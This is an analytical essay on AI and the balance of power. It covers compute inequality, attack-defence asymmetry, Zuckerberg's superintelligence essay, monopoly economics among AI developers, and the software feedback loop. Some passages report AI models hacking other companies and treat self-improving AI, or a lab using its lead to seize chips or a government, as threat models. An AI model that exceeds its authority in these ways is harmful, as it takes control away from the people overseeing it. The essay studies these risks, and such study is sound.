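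An AI that gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, it has the same chance of completing 693. Someone who needs only short tasks will hardly notice the difference, but someone with long projects can give the AI tasks ten times as long. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute, so 1,000 times the compute would cut errors by a factor of about three. If strength in a contest rose in proportion to the length of task an AI could finish, *m* would be only about 0.15, and the side with 1,000 times the compute would win 74 per cent of the time. That is a much smaller advantage than in Hex, and it isn't clear which figure is closer to the truth for a lawsuit or an election.

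Using more compute to run a model on a single task also tends to bring smaller and smaller gains, so a rich litigant may gain little by having an AI think a thousand times longer about one legal brief. But the litigant could file a thousand lawsuits, and a political party could hold a separate conversation with every voter. Fogelson and colleagues leave open how much an actor gains by running a model on more tasks, which may matter most for the balance of power.

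Military history suggests that *m* can change with technology. *State Capacity*, which uses data from 374 battles, finds evidence that money became more important to winning as military technology changed in early modern Europe. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) reviews a statistical analysis of battles since 1600 in which better leadership raised an attacker's chance of winning by about 45 percentage points. Increasing the attacker's numbers from twice the defender's to three times added only about 5. The historians who rated leadership knew who had won, so the leadership figure may be too high. If both armies took advice from the same AI, differences in leadership might shrink, and numbers would matter more.

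Hirshleifer discusses a second formula, in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' resources instead of their ratio. It fits conflicts where the weaker side can hide or the stronger side is badly informed. Under this formula, even a side that commits nothing keeps some chance of winning. But growth can make the weaker side worse off, because if both sides get ten times as much compute, the ratio stays the same while the difference becomes ten times as large.

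People with weaker AI agents may not notice that they are losing. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents trade their belongings in four parallel markets. In two of the markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and paid $2.45 less when buying, which are large differences given the median price of $12. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically.

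That experiment gave people unequal models rather than unequal compute, and other results are less clear. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the small GPT-4o-mini earned an expected $2,782 as a buyer, compared with $2,059 for the more capable GPT-5.2. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports no consistently strong link between a model's size and its results. Where weaker agents do lose, *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two possible remedies: a basic service for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials wouldn't help much when people can't choose their opponent, such as an employer or an insurer.

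Zuckerberg answers that Meta will offer free versions to billions of people and auction extra compute to those who want to pay. He expects the auction to keep prices as low as possible and direct compute to the uses people collectively value most. But what people bid depends on what they can afford. A hedge fund can outbid a tenant facing eviction, even if the tenant needs the compute far more. A guaranteed ration of compute for each person would suit his argument better. People could also pool their compute, as they pool resources in unions and class actions. A thousand tenants could then match one large landlord if they managed to act together.

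### When attack is cheaper than defence

Even equal compute wouldn't protect people from attacks that are much easier to carry out than to stop. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons would have been a black ball if anybody could have made them at home from common materials. Physicists didn't know in advance that making a bomb would be so hard.

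Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so much that at least a few would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

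When access is wide, even a tiny proportion of users is a lot of people. If five billion people had a dangerous ability and one in 50 million wanted to use it for mass murder, there would be 100 potential attackers. Even if defences stopped each of them with 99 per cent reliability, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. Getting that chance below 1 per cent would take about 99.99 per cent reliability. Deterrence, which may restrain nuclear states, wouldn't do much against attackers who are anonymous or willing to die.

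The balance-of-power argument needs a favourable offence-defence balance, and a general measure of AI ability can't show whether that balance exists. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a model that is slightly better at finding weaknesses may help attackers, while one that is better at writing repairs or detecting intruders may help defenders. They also note that some harms become possible once a model passes a fixed threshold. As hardware and algorithms improve, cheap models will eventually pass it too, so restricting the best models only delays the spread of dangerous abilities. The case for building defences first is that people can use the delay to repair systems and prepare for attacks.

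Zuckerberg's general reply is that police forces and armies will have more compute than criminals, and sometimes better models. This may well be true, but the same inequality threatens the balance of power, because a government with enough AI to stop every dangerous individual could also suppress a peaceful opposition. Zuckerberg wants to limit that risk by giving people private agents that not even Meta can look into, and by restricting individuals only when truly necessary. But privacy also makes it harder to detect the few people planning an attack.

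In cybersecurity, defenders have considerable long-term advantages. They can search their own code before releasing it and send one fix to millions of machines. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence eventually to make most of the world's code verifiably secure. He says Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has already used open models to patch weaknesses after an attack.

The transition is more dangerous. An attacker needs only one weakness, and many hospitals and small firms install security patches late or never. A published patch can also show attackers where the weakness is, as in the test where an open-weight model turned Firefox patches into working attacks. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times.

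Zuckerberg proposes that AI companies give the US government early versions of new models, together with engineers who can help secure critical systems. Some systems would then be secured before the models are released. But he generally opposes delaying a release unless American companies are more than a few months ahead, and says that even a month could add significant risk to American leadership. Without a delay, the models would come out whether or not this work was finished, and small organisations would probably be the last to get help.

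Disease is harder to defend against, because even if AI could design a vaccine in a day, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and deliver it to billions while the disease spread. Stockpiles of protective equipment, cleaner indoor air, and checks on who buys dangerous materials can be in place before anyone knows what the disease will be. Zuckerberg also favours controls on physical materials and faster approval of new treatments.

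But Zuckerberg would wait for harmful examples to emerge before changing his strategy on access. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, the journalist Casey Newton objects that this offers no way to handle a disaster too large to learn from, such as an engineered pandemic. The objection seems right. Zuckerberg observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is no money in it. But the reason may also be that few people had the skill, and if so, AI could remove the main obstacle.

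One compromise is the good-faith actor principle, under which a frontier system only has to be safe in the hands of people trying to do good, because people trying to cause harm don't get full access. Governments already treat nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens in roughly this way. As with vetted release, the public could still benefit from medicines developed with the system, and developers could avoid safeguards that make it less useful to honest researchers.

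It is hard to decide who is acting in good faith. Whoever does the vetting could exclude critics and competitors, and a government that passes today may be abusive in ten years. Restrictions also become much less effective once an open-weight model has the same ability. The principle is therefore more convincing for a narrow set of biological abilities, where few people need access and a mistake could be irreversible, than for cybersecurity.

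### If one system improves itself

A third problem, which Zuckerberg himself raises, is that once AI systems can improve themselves, a company that doesn't devote substantial compute to self-improvement will fall behind. He suggests that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of computing power. It could then have more intelligence than everyone else's systems combined while running on a fraction of the world's compute.

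That fraction could be very small. If a system has a share *s* of the world's compute and uses it *k* times as efficiently as others do, it outweighs everyone else combined when *s* × *k* is greater than 1 − *s*. If *k* is 100, just under 1 per cent of the world's compute is enough.

His remedy is for Meta, other AI companies and cloud providers to build so much compute that they can use enough of it on self-improvement to stay competitive and still devote the large majority to people's own goals. This doesn't work by itself. Suppose they devote 20 per cent of the compute to self-improvement and 80 per cent to everyone else. If the self-improving systems use compute 100 times as efficiently as everyone else's, those systems have 25 times the effective compute of everyone else combined.

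The remedy could succeed if everyone's agents quickly received the same efficiency gains, because the 80 per cent would then count in full. But Zuckerberg proposes nothing that would require a company to share a discovery that could make it unbeatable. He also considers that several companies might achieve self-improvement at about the same time and check each other. Whether they could depends on how quickly the leader would pull ahead through the software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software. Finally, he proposes that companies watch these systems carefully and coordinate if they see signs of harmful behaviour. But a company has no reason to report a problem if its system is doing exactly what it wants.

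Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, proposes a more gradual way to keep the balance. Developers would first give everyone an AI assistant that is clever but not superintelligent. They would then repeatedly improve it and release each new generation to everyone, keeping each improvement too small for the new generation to defeat all the old ones combined. A developer that kept the newest version to itself would risk a conflict it couldn't win. By the inequality above, a developer with a fifth of the world's compute would have to keep each generation less than four times as effective as the last.

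Dickens gives this plan perhaps a 1 to 10 per cent chance of keeping developers from withholding AI, and doubts it would help at all with cheap attacks. The plan would need an international agreement, monitoring of chips, and a way to shut down developers who broke the rules. Dickens would rather use such an agreement to pause frontier development, because a pause seems no harder to arrange and is less risky. Wide distribution would also create many powerful AIs with conflicting goals, which might threaten or fight each other. It would do little for animals, who can't use an assistant to defend their interests.

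Dickens also distinguishes giving everyone AI from putting a democratic government in charge of it, though people often call both "democratic". A government with the only superintelligence could impose the majority's wishes on everyone else, and citizens would keep their civil liberties only as long as the government allowed it. But that government would also be better able to stop a lone attacker, so the choice depends partly on whether one fears attackers or rulers more.

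### Meta's interests

Zuckerberg's recommendations would also benefit Meta. Among those that would, Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Meta's rival Anthropic, lists faster construction of data centres, fewer restrictions on training data, and legal protection for distillation. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* notes that the letter leaves out advertising, which brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter. In *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality*, Austin (2026), formerly Meta's vice president of civil rights, asks how praise for a balance of power fits with the tens of millions of dollars Meta is spending against candidates who favour AI regulation.

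Some of these interests affect whether the argument works, though they don't make it wrong. Austin warns that advertisers could pay for influence over what a free assistant recommends. A billion agents that favour the same advertisers, or that one company can alter at will, would do little to check that company. People would have only the lowest degree of access, the use of a service, while a real balance of power requires higher degrees of access.

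Open models would give users more independence. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that usually opposes Meta, agrees with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is vital for preventing domination by a few. But its senior policy counsel, Matt Lane, told Chan and Ortutay that if everyone used Meta's systems, only Meta would benefit, even if they were fully open. He wants as much competition as possible.

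Meta released a small open model on the day the essay appeared, and Zuckerberg promises to release "some" others. The Cato Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, calls it an open question whether the company will act on the principles it advocates. Zuckerberg writes that nobody, himself included, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence, and he is giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria for releasing models. But he still controls the company, and a controlling shareholder can usually replace directors who oppose him.

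## Whether the AI market tends towards monopoly

Competition between developers would limit what an AI company could do to the people who depend on it. But competition doesn't last in every industry. Where one large firm can supply everybody more cheaply than several smaller ones, the smaller ones tend to fail or merge. Water supply is the textbook example, because a second network of pipes under the same streets would cost a huge amount without supplying any more water. AI is somewhat similar, since a model costs a lot to train and much less to run.

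### A natural monopoly in numbers

Suppose that training a model costs $10 billion, that running it costs $1 per million tokens, and that customers want 10 billion of these million-token units over the model's life. If one firm serves everyone, training adds $1 to the cost of each unit, so the average cost is $2. If two equal firms each train a model and sell 5 billion units, training adds $2 and the average cost is $3. With *n* equal firms, the average cost is

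*c* + *nF*/*Q*

where *c* is the running cost per unit, *F* the cost of training and *Q* the total demand. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can meet the whole demand more cheaply than two or more could.

At any price between $2 and $3, a firm with all the customers makes a profit, but two firms that split them evenly both lose money. At $2.50, the single firm would earn $5 billion, while each of the two would lose $2.5 billion. Their losses can grow, because once both have spent the money to train their models, either firm gains from any sale above $1. If customers think the models are interchangeable, the firms will undercut each other until the price is close to $1 and each has lost nearly its whole $10 billion. Economists call this Bertrand competition. One firm may then give up, and the survivor can raise its price. A newcomer that foresees such a price war may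 never enter, even if the monopolist charges $5.

Rivals can still survive if their models differ enough that customers will pay $3 or more for the one they prefer. If customers would still buy 10 billion units at $5, the market could support four equal firms. A growing market also helps rivals. If demand rose tenfold and training cost the same, the average cost would be $1.10 with one firm and $1.20 with two, and a slightly better product could outweigh that difference. But if training costs also rose tenfold, the averages would return to $2 and $3.

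Whether the AI market tends towards monopoly depends a lot on whether training costs or demand grow faster. Korinek and Vipra (2024) argued in *Concentrating Intelligence* that rising training costs quickly reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. They also expected the market to grow, and couldn't tell which effect would be stronger.

Figures from Anthropic suggest that demand has so far grown faster than the cost of compute. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, 13 times that of a year earlier. Over the same period, according to Sacra, a research site for investors, the company's spending on compute and infrastructure grew only about 4.3-fold, to $18.8 billion. But this is one unusually successful company, and its spending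 covers both training and serving customers. The trend also reversed in the third quarter, when revenue fell from 2.08 times compute spending to 1.72 times.

The example probably understates how much of a developer's cost is fixed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. If demand were lower than expected, a developer with such contracts would have a strong reason to cut prices to almost nothing, and rivals without years of funding would suffer most.

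### The market in late 2026

The number of frontier developers depends on where one draws the line. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, compares Anthropic with the rest of a "Frontier Five". Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, start from a list of 36 major model providers, most of them well behind the leaders.

Among large AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI have the recent revenue figures that are easiest to compare. The figures below come from an Anthropic filing described in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), from *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) and, for OpenAI's loss, from *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

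| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | About 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Revenue compared with a year earlier | About 12 times | Almost 3 times |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |

Anthropic took 63 per cent of the two companies' combined revenue, up from under 30 per cent a year before. The figure leaves out Google and other developers, so it isn't a share of the whole market. The two companies may also count sales through cloud providers differently. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* expected regulators to look closely at this, because a developer can report either the full price a customer pays or only what remains after the cloud provider's cut.

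Even so, the market has changed a lot since 2023. At the end of that year, according to figures Korinek and Vipra cite, OpenAI's models accounted for 69 per cent of spending on generative AI, with 39 per cent through OpenAI's own products and 30 per cent through Microsoft's. Google had 7 per cent, and Anthropic was too small to appear separately. The market then looked much like one that would tip permanently to its first leader, but it didn't.

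The layers beneath the models are more concentrated. Anthropic, for example, rents much of its compute from Amazon and Google, two of the three companies that control most of the world's supply. Futurum Group lists agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, another five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom, and the use of two data centres belonging to SpaceX, which has its own AI division. Nvidia still dominates AI chips. Its share looks lower than the 98 per cent that Korinek and Vipra quote for early 2024, but that estimate covered only graphics processors in data centres. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have become less dependent on Nvidia by designing their own chips, but they still need a manufacturer, and TSMC usually makes the most advanced kinds.

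### What favours a few large firms

When chips are scarce, a company that can commit money years ahead pays less for them. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to compute bought at short notice, which Nolan reports costs it "significantly more" than compute under long contracts. Anthropic has now committed to spend about $895 billion in total, mostly on compute and infrastructure. A start-up can't make commitments like that, so it always has to buy at the higher short-term prices. Large buyers have the same advantage with memory chips, because they can reserve a factory's output before smaller buyers get to it.

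Suppliers may also favour some developers over others. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, TSMC and the memory maker Micron all bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside its stock-market listing, according to Lichtenberg. A chip firm that owns part of one developer gains a little by serving that developer first in a shortage, though it risks driving its other customers to a competitor. But scarcity also works against monopoly, because no developer has enough chips to serve the whole world, and customers whom the leader turns away or charges too much will go elsewhere.

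Feedback from users seems to matter less than one might expect. Korinek and Vipra point out that a chatbot's users don't directly benefit from each other, as members of a social network do. Their conversations give the developer training data, but this isn't the main source of improvement, and a developer with less data can narrow the leader's advantage if the value of extra data falls quickly. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* that OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million subscribers. Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses, still overtook OpenAI in revenue.

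Habit also protects a leader. PitchBook conservatively estimated Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140 per cent, meaning that its business customers from a year earlier now spend 40 per cent more in total, even counting those who left. This increase could partly reflect reluctance to switch, but it could equally be because the models became more useful.

Control of distribution is probably the stronger force. Many businesses buy AI through the cloud account they already have, and Lichtenberg reports that such sales made up about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Amazon, Google and Microsoft take a fee on these sales, can see Anthropic's prices and terms on their platforms, and sell competing models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the three companies may put their own need for compute first. OpenAI, by contrast, depended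 on one cloud. According to 杨, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that its contract with Microsoft's Azure had restricted the company and that Anthropic's success showed the value of selling through several clouds.

Cen and colleagues mapped links among about 9,700 organisations using more than 13,000 public documents. They warn about circular flows of money, in which one company invests in a second, which spends or invests the money in ways that bring it back to the first. Google, for example, has put some $33 billion into Anthropic, which has promised to spend nearly four times as much on Google's services. Such a loop may simply reflect that both companies expect to do well, but it can also inflate their apparent value and spread a failure from one to the other. The map leaves out private deals, so the true network is presumably denser.

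Finally, a developer can use its own best model to build the next one. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop, and think that in the extreme case it could leave one laboratory so far ahead that it dominates the market. Whether that happens depends on how fast the software feedback loop runs. None of the other forces alone could plausibly make a lead of a few months permanent.

### What keeps rivals in business

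Competitors have caught up with the leading AI models quickly. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, no other model matched OpenAI's GPT-4. A year later, 14 companies had models that outperformed the original GPT-4 in a public test where people compared answers. In those comparisons, the top model had only a 57 per cent chance of beating the fifth. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three 17 months after its founding, so a very rich newcomer could catch up from nothing at that time. A newcomer may not be able to do the same now, because the largest training runs already cost something over $100 million in 2023 and spending on them was roughly tripling each year.

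Customers also switch between AI companies. In the third quarter of 2026, cheaper and better models brought OpenAI a surge of revenue, mostly from businesses. But Landymore, relaying *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and a fifth below what the company had hoped for, largely because its new model, GPT-6.2, had disappointed customers. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, a concession that a secure monopolist wouldn't need to make.

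Switching between models is easy partly because many programs need only a small code change to send the same request to a different model. AI agents could make switching harder. An agent that has spent two years learning how a company works, with access to its files and permission to spend its money, would be much harder to replace than a chatbot. Korinek and Vipra recommend common technical standards for business users, which would help more if companies could move an agent's records and permissions to another provider.

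Specialised models leave room for smaller firms. Adapting an existing model to one purpose costs far less than training a new one, and Korinek and Vipra note that hospitals and manufacturers often own the data this requires. A firm with the best model of how turbines fail may keep its customers for years. But such a firm usually starts from someone else's general model, so a monopolist in general models would still have power over it unless a good open-weight model was available.

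Open weights also limit prices, at least for work that an open model about three months behind the frontier can do. Some rich companies have commercial reasons to support their continued release. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want American developers to release open weights. Nvidia sells more chips if models are cheap, and Meta earns its money from advertising. Korinek and Vipra describe Meta's early open models as competition pushing the price to zero. These motives could change, since a company that gives models away to weaken its rivals has less reason to continue once it is ahead.

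Investors also help keep rival developers in business. *The Intelligence Consolidation*, by tmychow, points out that the venture capital firm Sequoia has backed seven AI developers and Andreessen Horowitz six, even though large economies of scale would seem to favour funding only one. The firms may expect several developers to succeed, or they may not know which one will. But Landymore reports that OpenAI had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target. If investors stopped funding losses of $13.5 billion a quarter, the number of frontier developers could fall quickly.

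On this evidence, the most likely outcome is a few large developers that compete hard on price and quality but depend on an even smaller group of chip and cloud companies. This forecast holds only as long as other developers can copy what the leader discovers.

### Market share, profits and power over a state

Anthropic has a large market share but not much profit or political power, even though people often treat a large share as proof of one or the other.

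It had more revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter but still made an operating loss of $567 million. Excluding pay in shares and the cost of matching employees' donations, its profit margin was 15 per cent, down from 19 per cent the quarter before. Its headline net loss of $23.3 billion is a poor guide to how the business is doing, because most of it is an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that holders can convert into shares. In the worked example, a firm that sold every unit at $2 would have the entire market and no profit. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration by itself isn't a reliable measure of market power. A firm may have a large share because it is efficient, and its share also depends on how the market is defined. Anthropic would look dominant in a market for AI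 that businesses use to write software, and much smaller in one that included all chatbots.

Commercial success also does not protect a company from its government. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* reports that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models. The Pentagon usually reserves this label for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic went to court over it. A state that can shut a company out of government work and a court that can overrule the state are both the kind of checks that a true AI monopoly would lack.

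Conversely, a company with hardly any market share could have power over a state. It might run the software that defends the country's networks, or it might have a far better model than anyone else and not sell access to it. Market statistics would not show the danger in the second case. So a competitive market is some evidence against an AI monopoly, because it shows that several organisations have models of similar ability, but this evidence covers only the models they sell.

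### Who owns the companies

A market with many sellers can still have few owners. The share offerings of 2026 were the largest in history. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading.

The public bought only a small part of Anthropic. The offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, which means it sold about 980 million shares, or roughly 7 per cent of the company on the same share count that gives Amazon 14.6 per cent. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20 per cent of the offering for ordinary investors, which is at most about 1.5 per cent of Anthropic. Ownership should spread somewhat over time, because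 index funds, and through them many Americans' retirement accounts, will come to hold the shares (Revell, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, 2026). People without savings, and most people outside rich countries, won't benefit from that.

Lichtenberg puts Amazon's stake in Anthropic at about $161 billion and Google's 13.4 per cent stake at about $147 billion, and calculates that together they have a paper gain of roughly $260 billion. If Amazon could convert all its notes, it would own 23.6 per cent. These shares carry no votes. Wise (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO Live* that the seven co-founders control the company through a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes. Most of the financial gain can therefore go to one group while another makes the decisions, and the public has little share in either.

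Shared ownership can also weaken competition without any agreement between the companies. If Google's Gemini wins a customer who would have brought Anthropic $100 in profit, Google's stake in Anthropic loses about $13.40 in value, so the customer is worth that much less to Google than to an independent rival. The effect is modest, and Google still has plenty of reason to compete. It would grow with the size of a firm's stake and the number of rivals it had invested in.

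*Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026), a newsletter essay, relays a comparison by the financier Steven Rattner. At the close of Anthropic's first day of trading, its 5,300 or so founders and employees held shares worth $433 billion, while the poorest third of American households, about 45 million, had a combined net worth of $432 billion. The comparison is a bit unfair, because many poor households have debts nearly as large as their assets, so their net worth would be close to zero whatever happened in AI. The shares also fell 8.5 per cent the next day. Still, Anthropic had just gone through months of discounts and slowing growth in a contested market, and that competition did not stop a few thousand people from becoming this rich. Spreading ownership would need tools other than competition, such as taxes or public ownership funds.

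### What competition law can and cannot do

Competition authorities can block mergers and punish a dominant firm for shutting out its rivals. In AI, these powers are most useful where a company controls something its competitors need. An authority could stop a cloud provider from refusing compute to a rival developer, or from using what it learns about a customer's prices to undercut that customer. Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring companies to keep some kinds of data separate, as the European Union's Digital Markets Act does for the largest platforms. They also suggest that developers might one day have to serve similar customers on similar terms, as electricity companies do.

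In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. That July, American, British and European authorities issued a joint statement about concentrated control of AI's inputs. Companies had also found ways to combine without a formal merger. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid it $650 million for a licence.

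This scrutiny didn't stop the partnerships from growing. By November 2026 Amazon and Google had together put about $51 billion into Anthropic, and Khan said the stakes created "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Non-voting shares are probably harder to challenge, because they give the investor little formal control. The investor's influence comes through the contracts for compute and distribution, which an authority would have to examine one by one.

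The law can't do much about a monopoly that arises from costs. In the United States, a monopoly is legal if the firm won it with a better or cheaper product. Breaking up a natural monopoly would normally raise costs, from $2 to $3 a unit in the worked example. With AI, unlike water pipes, each successor company could take a full copy of the existing model. The extra cost would come with the next generation, when each successor had to pay for its own training run or fall behind. The other traditional remedy, regulating the monopoly's prices, is difficult when the product changes every few months and the regulator knows far less about it than the company does.

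More competition isn't always safer. Korinek and Vipra accept that rivalry can lead developers to neglect safety, and that open releases, which greatly help competition, might become too dangerous to allow. In that case, they think, safety would have to take priority over competition. An authority that approved a merger or a joint project for safety reasons would be accepting a greater risk of monopoly.

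Delay may be the biggest practical problem. Korinek and Vipra warn that action after a merger often comes too late, because the valuable knowledge has already moved, and they want stronger powers to block harmful deals beforehand. Major competition cases can take years, while Anthropic's revenue went from less than half of OpenAI's to well above it in twelve months. An authority can tolerate that delay as long as the leading company keeps changing. It would have much less time if a developer's own AI began to extend its lead. A company that kept its best model for internal use might also not appear in any market the authority was watching.

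## How a small lead in AI could become permanent

A lead of a few months in AI probably won't last under ordinary market forces, because rivals copy what works and customers switch. But if a developer's AI did the research for its next AI, the developer could pull further ahead every month. That might eventually give one company or country enough power to override everyone else.

### The software feedback loop

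AI developers improve their software by finding better training methods, better data and ways to run finished models with less computing power. If AI systems took over all of this research while the supply of chips stayed the same, each improvement would let those chips do more research, which would tend to bring the next improvement sooner. But researchers usually find the easy ideas first, so each improvement also takes more work than the last.

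Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare these two effects using *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort (all the relevant research done so far) doubles. Quality here means how much useful research a fixed set of chips can do. If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative research effort makes the software four times as good.

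For quality to double, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before, but software that is twice as good does that work twice as fast. So each doubling takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. If *r* is greater than 1, this number is less than 1 and progress speeds up. If *r* is exactly 1, progress is exponential, and if *r* is less than 1, it slows down.

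If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes four months, the next three take about 2.8, 2.0 and 1.4 months. Suppose a rival with the same chips starts the same process three months after the leader. At month four, the leader has doubled its software's quality once and the rival trails by less than one doubling. At month twelve, the leader has completed about six doublings and the rival about three, so the leader's software is about eight times as good, even though the rival is still only three months behind.

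| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Leader's advantage at month 4 | Leader's advantage at month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 | The same | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1.7 times | 8 times |

Progress can be fast even when *r* is below 1. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, *r* is 0.7 but the first doubling takes only a month. Software then improves about 30-fold in a little under a year before slowing down. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to today's yearly progress from software and hardware together.

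### What the model leaves out

When *r* is 2, the doubling times in the example add up to 13.7 months, at which point the formula gives infinitely good software. Something must slow the process before then, and one candidate is the time needed to train each new model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) defines the generation time as the time for one trip around the loop. It proves that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, which seems highly unlikely in practice. Progress could still be faster than exponential.

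A lead grows much more slowly if better software starts doing research only when a new model finishes training. If that happens once every three months and *r* is still 2, the leader's software after a year is about 9 times as good as at the start, instead of 68 times, and only about twice as good as the rival's. The gap doesn't reach a factor of eight until month 21, which would give the rival and everyone else nine more months to respond.

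The model also assumes that ten researchers working for one month achieve as much as one researcher working for ten months. But researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Eth and Davidson note that accounting for this duplication would bring every case closer to steady exponential growth, though AI researchers might coordinate better than people do. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes diminishing returns to parallel work and a limit on how good software can become.

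Such limits would stop the gap from growing forever. If a shortage of compute for experiments kept software from doubling more than once a month, a three-month lead would never be worth more than a factor of eight. If software approached a ceiling, the leader would slow down first and the rival would reach the same level three months later. So a lead in software is temporary unless the leader uses it to get something more lasting, such as most of the world's chips or control of a government.

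The model also holds hardware constant, which understates the leader's advantage because a developer with better AI could probably buy or design more chips. It overstates that advantage by assuming that the rival learns nothing from the leader.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* from human research by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the total research behind it grew. Eth and Davidson collected the following figures, the first five from work by Epoch AI and the last from their own rough calculation.

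| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The estimate for image recognition, which is probably the most relevant to modern AI, has a 90 per cent range from 0.8 to 2.4, so *r* could be above or below 1. The figure for algorithms in general comes from dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which is a very loose measure of research effort.

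Eth and Davidson's best guess for *r* in AI software is between 1 and 4, with high uncertainty. They used judgement to adjust the measured values upward, because the measurements leave out some kinds of progress. Improvements made after a model's main training could as much as double *r*, and new abilities, as opposed to more efficient versions of old ones, might double it again.

Most of these estimates may be too high because they measure research effort by counting people, while the compute behind the largest AI models grew about fourfold a year over the same period. If researchers made some of their discoveries because they could run more and bigger experiments, *r* would be lower on a fixed set of chips. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed set of chips can run more of them, but this helps only if results from small experiments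 also hold for large models.

On this evidence, *r* is somewhat more likely to be above 1 than below it, but whether it is 1.2 or 3 matters a great deal to anyone trying to catch up. The estimates also date from March 2025, before AI did much of the research itself.

### How much AI research AI can do

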